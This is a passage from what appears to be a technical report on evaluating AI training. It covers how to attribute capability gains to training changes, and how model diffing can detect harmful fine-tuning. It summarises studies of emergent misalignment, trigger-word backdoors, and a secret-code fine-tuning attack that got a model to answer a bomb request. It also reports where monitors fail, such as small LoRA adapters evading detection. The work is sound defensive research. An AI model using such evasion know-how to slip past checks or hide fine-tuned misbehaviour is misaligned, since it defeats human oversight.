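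*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that 60–95% of the performance gains came from scaling up compute and 5–40% from better algorithms. But Ho and colleagues warn that these contributions are hard to separate because developers introduced both changes at the same time.

The same problem arises in smaller comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning recipe that greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed on Llama. It attributes the difference to Qwen having seen far more reasoning in mid-training, a stage of further training on selected data between pre-training and fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the models come from different companies and differ in other ways too. An experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, described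 in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), is better evidence because they changed the data themselves. They continued a model's pre-training on text rich in particular reasoning behaviours. The model, which had stopped improving under reinforcement learning, then improved.

### Matched and randomised runs

The most reliable design is to train matched models with and without the intervention, several times each. A single pair can't separate the effect from random variation in training. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points. Five runs on each side reduce this to 1.9 points. A single pair also can't be used to estimate the standard deviation between identical runs, and *Deep Ignorance* has only one pair for each of its filters.

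Randomisation can reduce the number of training runs needed. Suppose a developer has documents about 200 software flaws. It includes the documents on 100 of them, chosen at random, in the training data and tests the finished model on all 200. Because the choice was random, the model's success rate on the other 100 shows roughly how it would have done on the included flaws without the documents. If the model exploits 60% of the included flaws and 35% of the others, the documents raised success on the flaws they describe by about 25 percentage points more than on the rest. The documents may also have taught a general skill that helps with every flaw, but this comparison does not measure that effect. Measuring it would require a twin model trained without any of the documents.

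Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in one training run. They retrained a public model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data. One experiment added texts about invented entities, which the model could not have learned about elsewhere. Another added the answers to benchmark questions. Answers repeated 4 times raised the model's score by about 1 percentage point, and answers repeated 144 times raised it by 19. The original public model was the matched reference for the whole run.

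If one experiment alters the result of another, the evaluator can't interpret either on its own. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by training existing checkpoints further, and found negligible interactions. They also reproduced five results that other researchers had obtained in separate runs. But their interventions were small and mostly concerned unrelated subjects. Cyber data and reinforcement learning on cyber tasks would be much more likely to interact.

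### Removing one component

If a developer has made ten changes to its training recipe, it can train one model with all ten changes and ten more models that each leave one out. Researchers call this ablation. Each of the ten models forms a matched comparison with the full one, but the comparison measures only what the finished recipe would lose without that change.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to study how much compute various improvements save. They varied one component at a time in a small transformer, the network design behind current language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. Effective compute depends on such efficiency estimates, so a developer that multiplied separate gains would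 overstate the growth in effective compute almost threefold.

Removing a component can also have a different effect in a larger model. In scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. These models had at most 29 million parameters, so an ablation at that size could badly understate what a component contributes to a frontier model.

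The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so its growth rate relative to transformers is zero.

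Developers also have to retune the remaining settings after removing a component. A learning rate chosen for the full recipe may suit the reduced one badly, and the measured effect then includes the loss in performance from poor tuning. According to Gundlach and colleagues, research on transformers found only a very small gap between SGD, a simple training algorithm, and Adam, the usual choice, once SGD had the right settings. Researchers had long regarded SGD as inherently worse for transformers.

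### Testing after every stage

A developer with only one training run can test the checkpoints from before and after each stage. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison usually provides, because a stored checkpoint doesn't improve by itself, whereas a patient may recover without treatment. If the harness and elicitation quality stay the same, the earlier checkpoint's score is what the model would have scored had training stopped there. The difference in scores is therefore the effect of the whole stage on that model.

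Which part of the stage mattered remains unknown, since a stage may combine new data, new rewards and extra training time. The result also depends on earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial problems of controlled difficulty. On problems requiring 2 to 10 operations, the range covered by pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On harder problems it also raised pass@128, provided that the problems used for reinforcement learning were just beyond that range. Whether reinforcement learning added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable therefore depended on the pre-training data.

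An early stage may also have an effect that appears only later. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two branches of one model, with and without mid-training on 100 billion tokens. Both then went through the same fine-tuning and 20 steps of reinforcement learning:

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After 20 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt, without mid-training | 61.2% | 60.4% |
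| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt, with mid-training | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight attempts, without mid-training | 46.1% | 39.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight attempts, with mid-training | 44.9% | 46.1% |

Both tests consist of practical computing tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, mid-training adds about 2 points both at the start and at the end. On Terminal-Bench with eight attempts, it appears to lower the score by 1.2 points at the start and raise it by 6.8 points at the end. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with a set of 89 tasks, so the final gap would be only six tasks. The paper describes the experiment as a preliminary check and 20 steps as too few to measure what reinforcement learning adds.

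Later training can also hide what an earlier stage taught. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used mid-training to teach a model a charter of conduct. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model's choices differed from a control's by only 8%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then acted against it. These experiments concern behaviour, but an evaluator of capabilities could similarly miss what an earlier stage taught by testing only after the last one.

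### Difference-in-differences

Developers often want to know the effect of one ingredient while the rest of training continues. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a branch that receives the intervention with the change in a control branch that doesn't:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch with the intervention | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Control branch | 12 | 21 | 9 |

effect = (30 − 12) − (21 − 12) = 9 points

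The training that both branches shared improved the control branch by 9 points. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 18 points to the intervention.

Here the branches start with the same score, so comparing their final scores gives the same answer as comparing their changes. Comparing changes is useful when the starting scores differ. If the control had risen from 15 to 24, the final scores would differ by only 6 points, but the difference in changes would still be 9.

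This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both branches would have improved equally without the intervention. If the branches are copies of one checkpoint and receive the same training apart from the intervention, the assumption holds except for random variation. If the control is a different model, the assumption may be badly wrong. For example, if the branch that received the intervention began with better programming skills, it might have gained 15 points from the shared training and only 3 from the intervention.

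Equal starting scores don't guarantee parallel trends. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) proves that if two models have the same capability scores but respond differently to the same training, any prediction based only on those scores must be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the difference between their responses. For example, if two models both score 12 and would gain 5 and 15 points, a forecast based only on the 12 must miss one of the gains by at least 5 points. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the branches moved together at several earlier checkpoints. Such a history makes the assumption of parallel trends more credible but can't prove it.

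The baseline must also predate the intervention. If some of the new data was already used in an earlier stage, the baseline includes part of the effect and the estimate is too low. Lesci and colleagues call this assumption "no anticipation".

Subtracting several scores combines their errors. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the estimate has a standard error of √(4 × 2²) = 4 points, and the 95% interval for the 9-point effect runs from about 1 to 17. If both branches start from the same checkpoint, their shared baseline cancels out and the standard error falls to √(2 × 2²) ≈ 2.8 points, not counting variation between training runs.

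### Shares that depend on the order

Even a complete set of matched runs may not give each change a single share of the gain. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without new data | 10 | 20 |
| With new data | 15 | 45 |

The two changes together add 35 points. If the developer counts the data first, the data add 5 points and reinforcement learning adds 30. If it counts reinforcement learning first, reinforcement learning adds 10 points and the data add 25. Both splits rest on correct measurements. They differ because the changes work better together, as they did in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Testing after each stage produces only the split that matches the order of training.

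Ablation doesn't determine how much of the gain each change caused either. Removing the data from the full model lowers the score by 25 points and removing reinforcement learning lowers it by 30. These drops add up to 55 points, but the total gain was only 35. Adding each change alone to the original model raises the score by 5 and 10 points respectively, which accounts for only 15 points of the gain.

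Changes can also substitute for each other. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a paper on investment, gives an example in which whichever of two features comes first receives all the credit. Two training sets that teach the same exploit would behave like this. Removing either one alone would have no effect, but removing both would eliminate the ability.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a change's contribution over every possible order. With two changes there are two orders:

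data = (5 + 25) / 2 = 15

reinforcement learning = (10 + 30) / 2 = 20

The shares add up to the full 35 points. This average is the only rule with all four properties listed in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). The shares always add up to the total, changes that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a change that never contributes gets nothing. If an analyst adds two measures together, each change's share of the combined measure is the sum of its shares for the two.

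The number of models needed doubles with each added change. Five changes can be made in 120 orders (k! for k changes) and require 32 trained models (2ᵏ), one for each combination of changes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the method to banks' financial forecasts, where rerunning the forecast with a different input takes much less computation than training a language model.

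### What a Shapley share means

If the four scores come from matched runs, each difference between adjacent cells is the causal effect of a decision. Removing the data from the finished model's training would lower its score by 25 points, while adding the data without reinforcement learning would have raised the score by 5. The 15 points attributed to the data are the average of these two effects and may not be the effect of any decision the developer could take.

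Saying that the data caused 43% of the gain can therefore mislead. If the developer's danger threshold is 30, both changes were necessary to cross it, so removing either would bring the model back below it. The developer should choose which to remove by considering the drawbacks of removing each and how well the removal would last.

Shares also depend on how the evaluator divides up the changes. Suppose reinforcement learning consists of new tasks and a new grader, neither of which has any effect without the other. If the evaluator counts them separately, there are three changes including the data, and the Shapley value gives each of them 11.7 points. The data's share falls from 15 to 11.7, although the models and scores are the same.

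The attribution also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the data's average share of the gain falls only from 43% to 41%, but the interaction shrinks from 57% of the total gain to 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, made a similar check on their Shapley shares for image classifiers and found that the results held up.

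Averaging over orders also can't correct for poor comparisons. The shares that Ho and colleagues reported are also Shapley values, but they come from a formula fitted to historical models, not from controlled training runs. If the formula doesn't correctly separate the effects of algorithms and compute, the averages won't either.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of seven public datasets and seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The sum of a fixed effect for each dataset and one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they concluded that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent.

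Their efficiency figures point to more overlap than this suggests. The separate compute savings of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44, but they measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The grid also used only one run per combination, so the effect of interactions can't be separated from noise in the remaining 12%. Patel and Han caution that data may matter less for larger models.

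### Controls for narrow training

A good control should differ from the trained model only in the feature under study. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. To test whether fine-tuning itself or practice at writing code caused this, they trained a control model on secure code. They trained another on the same insecure code, but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. The controls showed little of the bad behaviour, so neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code alone could explain it. The behaviour depended on training the model to give insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

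This experiment measures propensity, and its controls would have a different role in a capability evaluation. An evaluator could still use the secure-code model to measure how much of a gain came from general coding practice. But the model trained to write insecure code for teaching saw the same technical content as the main model, so it should have gained about as much skill at writing insecure code. If both models improved equally on a test of that skill, the evaluator could attribute the gain to the code and not to the way users requested it.

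### Models with different histories

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmful training leaves a trace after safety training has restored good behaviour. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One branch received only safety training, on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained on harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both branches complied with fewer than 1% of the 320 harmful requests in the HarmBench test.

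The researchers then trained both branches on harmful answers, with the same examples in the same order, and compared each with its own baseline. This is a difference-in-differences in which the intervention is the earlier harmful training and the outcome is the response to later training. After 200 examples, the results averaged over three training runs were:

| Model size | Rise in compliance, safety training only | Rise in compliance, earlier harmful training | Difference |
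|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.3 points | 25.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 4 billion | 32.7 points | 44.8 points | 12.1 points |
| 7 billion | 43.2 points | 47.3 points | 4.1 points |

A single test after the safety training would have found almost no difference between the branches. All the models started near zero, so subtracting the baselines hardly changes the results, but it rules out the possibility that one branch was less safe to begin with.

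The evidence is clearest for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores between runs was more than 7 points in each branch, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. At 4 billion, the gap had disappeared after 800 examples. Earlier harmful training seems to make compliance return faster, but it didn't consistently raise the final level.

The design also does not establish what caused the difference. The branch with the harmful history had an extra training phase, and the direct branch had no harmless phase of equal length, so some of the gap could come from additional training of any kind. A third branch, trained first on 1,000 harmless examples, would test this, as the secure-code model did for Betley and colleagues. The exposed branch's compliance may also have returned faster partly because the later training reused harmful answers from its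 first phase. Using new harmful examples in the later training would show how much this contributed.

HarmBench measures whether a model complies with a request, so these results don't show that the exposed branch had more dangerous knowledge. Yang and colleagues also looked for harmful concepts in the models' internal states, counting how many appeared among 20 candidate words at each point they examined. The average count was at most about 0.1 higher in the exposed branches. This difference is small, and it also concerns how accessible the concepts are, not whether the model could carry out a dangerous task.

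### When only one production run exists

A frontier developer usually has only one full training run, so what it can claim about the cause of a new ability depends on the other evidence it has:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Scores of two releases in the same harness | The new model performs better on this test |
| Checkpoints from before and after a stage | The stage as a whole raised this model's score |
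| Two branches from a late checkpoint, one with the new data | Adding the data at that point raised this model's score |
| Small twins | The data have this effect in smaller models |
| Repeated full-size runs with and without the data | Training with the data raises the score at full size |

For example, a developer whose model scored 15 before reinforcement learning and 45 after it can say that the stage raised the score by 30 points. It can't say that reinforcement learning would have produced the same gain without the new data, and in the example above it would have added only 10 points. It also can't say which tasks or rewards within the stage were responsible. The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview had the same limitation, since a faster trend didn't show whether AI or human research had caused it.

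A single training run can still provide useful comparisons if the developer saved checkpoints. Lesci and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to the original Pythia training runs. They measured how much better a model predicted a batch of texts after training on it, then subtracted the improvement on texts the model was never trained on. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and its patterns were stable enough that those in larger models could be predicted from smaller ones.

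This method requires no retraining, but it measures only how well a model remembers particular texts. A developer could use it to check whether a model retained a set of hazardous papers. It wouldn't show whether those papers made the model better at planning an experiment, because any general improvement would also help with the unseen texts and cancel out in the subtraction.

### What an outside reviewer would need

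To check a claim about what caused a change, a reviewer needs to know how the compared models were made and what else the developer tried, as well as having the records for rerunning the old model, such as its weights, settings and transcripts.

The reviewer needs a complete list of differences between the two branches. It should come from the configuration files and data records, because a written summary may omit changes the developer considered irrelevant. Each checkpoint should have a recorded parent and a hash, which is a short code computed from the checkpoint file. The hash changes if anyone alters the weights, so the reviewer can use it with the parent records to confirm that both branches started from the same model.

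The list of runs should include abandoned and unsuccessful ones. Suppose the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, as in the earlier example. A developer that trained five pairs and reported only the best would show an apparent effect of about 5 points on average, even if the intervention did nothing. A dated plan that names the comparison and the tests in advance makes this selection easier to detect.

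Reviewers also need the score for every combination the developer trained, with results for each task. A developer that reports only one order of attribution could make either the data or the reinforcement learning look unimportant. With all four scores, a reviewer can calculate the attribution in both orders and the interaction. The records should also state how much time and compute went into elicitation for each branch.

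Research teams can keep such records. The appendix to *DANGERLENS* describes an audit trail with checkpoint hashes, generation settings, and the versions of the automated judge and the analysis code. The trail also records failed measurements as incomplete instead of omitting them.

A commercial developer may be unwilling to publish its data and training methods, but it could show the records to a reviewer in confidence. It could also train an additional branch of the reviewer's choosing from a saved checkpoint. For example, if the developer attributes a rise in cyber ability to a new dataset, the reviewer could ask it to repeat the last training stage without that dataset, then test the resulting model independently.

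## Comparing the weights and activations of two checkpoints

A new checkpoint may score the same as the old one on every cyber and biology test and still have changed in a way that nobody tested. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) therefore describes the standard tests of new models as essential but limited. A developer that has kept the earlier weights can also search for changes directly by comparing the internals of the two models, which researchers call model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to the way programmers review the changes between two versions of their code instead of rereading the whole program.

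### Three kinds of difference

The simplest comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

This takes no prompts, but the models must have the same architecture, and a list of billions of small numbers doesn't show what the change does. An evaluator can instead compare activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes a text. For a text x, the activation difference is

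Δh(x) = h(after, x) − h(before, x)

*Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that comparing activations is limited by the texts the evaluator chooses. If fine-tuning taught a model to misbehave only after a secret password, the two checkpoints' activations may differ little on texts without it.

A third comparison uses the models' output probabilities. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The interpretability company Goodfire proposed exaggerating the change in these scores to bring out rare behaviour:

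ℓ(amplified) = ℓ(after) + α[ℓ(after) − ℓ(before)]

Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance that a model begins a harmful answer from 0.1% to 1%. An evaluator would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer begin. With α = 1, amplification raises the chance per attempt to about 9%, so about 31 attempts are enough. Amplification shows what kind of behaviour has become more likely, but the amplified rate doesn't measure how often the real model misbehaves.

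*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) uses two signals to try to detect whether someone has edited a model's weights to remove its refusals. The activation signal measures how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests, relative to a trusted reference. It misses edits that remove refusals in an unusual way. The weight signal detects those edits too, but it also responds to some harmless edits and can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them.

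### CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses activations to detect whether someone has mixed harmful examples into a model's fine-tuning data. The evaluator starts with a trusted base checkpoint, the fine-tuned checkpoint and 10 to 30 prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning. Nobody has to label the prompts as harmful or harmless. The evaluator runs each prompt through both models and takes the difference between their activations at one layer near the middle of the network.

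A sparse autoencoder, a small network that the evaluator has trained on the base model's activations, then splits the difference into separate features. The evaluator discards those that mainly reflect style and formatting, rebuilds the difference from the rest and squares its length:

S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

Here Δĥ is the filtered difference. Any fine-tuning changes the activations, so a high score alone is little reason for concern. The evaluator therefore needs a second reference, a harmless fine-tune of the same base model, and flags the suspect checkpoint if it scores much higher than that reference.

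Parekh tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, by fine-tuning it on medical advice of which 1% to 20% was harmful. Parekh measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. CANARY reached 1.000 even with 1% harmful data. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave about 0.5, so CANARY doesn't simply detect any change in the data.

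The abstract claims this result for four architectures, but the tests with 1% harmful data used only the Qwen model. With 5% or 10% harmful data, two of the other three models reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, and SmolLM2 reached about 0.82 because its scores varied much more after clean training. On Qwen, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the attacker used a very small LoRA adapter, an add-on that changes the weights in only a few directions.

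CANARY seems to detect whether harmful data is present, not how much there is. The gap between harmful and clean checkpoints was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.67 with 20%. Parekh estimates that the method could detect about 0.3% harmful data, but the formula behind this estimate assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the share of harmful data, and the measured gap did not.

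Parekh reports that the model produced harmful text, even with amplification, only once the harmful share reached 7.5%. But the output test had just 30 prompts, and no harmful answers in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. A larger test might have found the problem at a lower share.

### A bank of reference runs

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, work from the weights alone. They fine-tuned copies of a trusted model on harmful requests with compliant answers, on harmful requests with refusals, or on ordinary conversation, mathematics and programming. They averaged the weight differences within each group, then combined the refusal and ordinary averages into one harmless reference. For an unknown checkpoint, they find the mixture of references that best matches its weight difference:

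ΔW ≈ a · (harmful reference) + b · (harmless reference), with a and b at least 0

score = a / (a + b)

To test the score, they trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 19 proportions of harmful data, ten times each. The rank correlation between the proportion and the score was at least 0.986 for every model. They also trained pairs of models on identical prompts, with harmful answers for one and refusals for the other. The score rose with the share of harmful prompts only for the models trained on harmful answers, so it reflects the answers and not just exposure to dangerous subjects.

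A single reference run may be unusual, so Bao and colleagues varied the number of runs in each group. For each smaller size they drew five different banks, scored the same 90 checkpoints for each model and measured how much the scores varied between banks:

| Runs per group | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.073 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
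| 4 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

With one run per group, the choice of run could easily change a checkpoint's score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the researchers' criteria, four runs were enough for Llama and Mistral and eight for Qwen and OLMo.

The score probably steadies more slowly than the table suggests. Averaging 16 independent runs should reduce the variation fourfold, but it fell about thirteenfold for Llama and more than a hundredfold for Mistral. Bao and colleagues treat 16 runs as the full bank, so the larger samples share most of their runs, which partly explains why they agree. OLMo's variation rises at 16 runs, contrary to the pattern, but that figure may be a misprint for 0.006.

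The researchers then kept the references fixed and tested models trained on data that shared no prompts with the references' training data. The rank correlation stayed between 0.983 and 0.990, and the AUROC was 0.9998. The AUROC was only 0.911 on data similar to the references' data, so the new test may have been easier in some other way. Still, the method didn't depend on the tested models and the references sharing training examples.

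Detection depended on having seen the same kind of attack. When Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers only after a trigger word, the AUROC was 0.232, meaning the backdoored models usually looked safer than the clean ones. Adding backdoored runs to the references raised the AUROC to 0.721. An evaluator who wanted to find new cyber skills this way would presumably need reference runs trained on cyber attacks and others trained on harmless programming.

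Bao and colleagues also retested CANARY on their four larger models, where its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73. A method based on *Watch the Weights* did worse, at 0.57 to 0.66. The retest used models fine-tuned with small LoRA adapters, a weak point Parekh had already found, so it doesn't contradict the original result on Qwen. But it suggests that CANARY's perfect score won't carry over to other settings.

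### Trait-space monitoring

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses activations during training to look for the kind of broad misbehaviour seen in the insecure-code experiments.

They choose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they give the original model some system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it. The average difference in activations between the two sets of prompts defines a direction for that trait. During fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction since training began. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs uses these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and an alarm goes off if the predicted rate is above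 6%.

To check that the monitor doesn't react to fine-tuning in general, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained four models on each version with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs. Only the models trained on reckless answers crossed the 6% threshold. But the safe training still moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless training in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. Distance from the starting checkpoint is therefore a poor measure of danger without a harmless run for comparison.

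The best detector, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. A simpler linear formula gave a stranger result:

| Model | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.999 | 0 of 26 | 7 of 52 |
| Mistral | 1.000 | 0 of 33 | 45 of 45 |
| Qwen | 0.993 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemma | 0.999 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 49 |

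On Mistral, the formula ranked every dangerous checkpoint above every safe one, but it flagged the safe ones as well as the dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues don't explain this. A plausible explanation is that the formula's zero point was wrong. If it predicted 10% misaligned answers for safe checkpoints and 30% for dangerous ones, the ranking would be perfect, but both groups would be above 6% and so be flagged.

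The researchers already measure movement from the same model's starting checkpoint, so the error must arise when the formula converts movement into a predicted rate. Subtracting the rate predicted for a harmless fine-tune of the same model might correct it. In the example, that rate is 10%, so subtracting it would leave 0% for the safe checkpoints and 20% for the dangerous ones, and the 6% threshold would separate them. Nobody has tested this correction here, and it would fail if the formula's scale were wrong as well as its zero point. Each model would also need its own reference run, because on Qwen the formula erred in the opposite direction and missed every dangerous checkpoint.

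The starting checkpoint must also be sound. When Nghiem and colleagues began fine-tuning from models that were already misaligned, a monitor calibrated on clean models flagged none of the checkpoints. Recalibration helped only partly. At one of the better settings, the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others.

Monitoring activations didn't usually give advance warning either. Of 24 dangerous runs on other datasets, the monitor raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. But monitoring takes fewer resources than generating and grading hundreds of answers at every checkpoint.

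### Agents that question both models

An evaluator without access to the weights can still compare the two models' answers. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, investigate models that customers might create through a company's fine-tuning service. The agent could question the model before and after fine-tuning, read the training data, run a safety benchmark and write code. It then gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, with 20 audits of each:

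| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Comparing the models' answers was nearly useless until the agent had some idea of what to ask, and it got most of its ideas from the training data. In one attack, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers only to requests written in a secret code. The agent learned the code from three training examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model answered the question.

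The detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. It was measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, which allows only one mistake in the 100 audits of harmless models. With no mistakes allowed, the detection rate fell to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues did better by having another agent review ten audits. Using only questions and training data, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, but the test included only five harmless models, too few to show how often it would raise false alarms on others.

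Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be too high for a service with many customers. If one in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs is an attack, and a detector catches 56% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless jobs, only one in 19 of its alarms will be a real attack.

### Searching for unknown differences

Other researchers want to list the differences between two versions of a model without first deciding what counts as harmful. In the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, Anthropic interpretability researchers described a method that follows the features in a model's activations through successive rounds of fine-tuning. It separates the effects of new data from those of changes in the model, but it requires two checkpoints of the same model and their training data.

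*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends the search to unrelated models by learning one set of features for both and looking for features that only one model has. Its examples include a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and a mechanism for refusing to provide copyrighted material in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning can reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. An AI agent identified the purpose from the average difference. It did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the chat model it came from, although that difference also includes the effects of all the ordinary chat training. An earlier checkpoint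 than the ideal one may therefore be a good enough reference for this kind of search.

Comparing outputs may work just as well in some cases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the descriptions into a short list. This worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder to compare the answers.

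A search like this can produce many supposed differences, some of which will arise by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a difference from about 20 pairs of answers and tests it statistically on separate prompts. In *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent questions both models for up to ten turns and must either support a difference with evidence or report that it found none. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models and say that spot checks supported the differences it found.

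### Harmful training and new capabilities

Most of these studies detect harmful training or changed behaviour, and none shows that an evaluator can detect a newly acquired dangerous capability by comparing two checkpoints. The models that gave bad medical advice or complied with harmful requests could probably have written similar text before fine-tuning, so the training mainly changed their propensity to do so.

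The secret-code attack comes closest, because the fine-tuned model could use the code and the original model couldn't. But the code was a new way past the model's safeguards, and the agent's success doesn't show that the model had learned anything new about bombs. The agent also relied on examples from the training data to find the code.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) addresses whether a skill is new, though for a defensive task. It compares Foundation-Sec, a model fine-tuned for cybersecurity, with a Llama model of the same architecture. Both models recognise suspicious commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, through broadly the same internal components. Fine-tuning made the model rely on fewer of these components and strengthened its associations with particular words, but apparently didn't build a new detector. The comparison thus uses the models' internals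 to distinguish acquiring an ability from making an existing one easier to elicit. But the researchers chose the skill in advance, so the study doesn't show how to find an unknown ability.

Researchers could test each method directly on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. They could apply it to the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning on hazardous biology, with a second copy trained on harmless biology as the control, and see whether it detects the new knowledge without a biology test.

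## When the reference is another model or a world without AI

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know how much more harm people could do with it than without it. The developer therefore compares the model with something attackers can already use, such as another company's public model, or a search engine and a library. A comparison with the model's own earlier checkpoints wouldn't measure this difference, because attackers never had access to them.

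Comparing a model with an outside reference can show that it adds little risk, but not whether fine-tuning made it more capable. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of virology tasks before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards, while the strongest publicly downloadable model solves 40%. Releasing the new model would probably add little danger, since a slightly better one is already available. But a developer that tested only the fine-tuned model and the public one would not know about the 28-point gain. It would have no reason to find out which part of fine-tuning caused the gain, or to expect that the same recipe might take a larger model well past 40%.

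### Relative capability assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes two grounds on which a developer can accept a new model in a relative capability assessment, which compares it with a model already evaluated:

| The reference model is safe because | The new model must have | The conclusion also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks dangerous capabilities | Lower capabilities | Whether the original judgement was right |
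| Specific safeguards protect it | Similar capabilities and similar safeguards | Whether the safeguards work as well on the new model |

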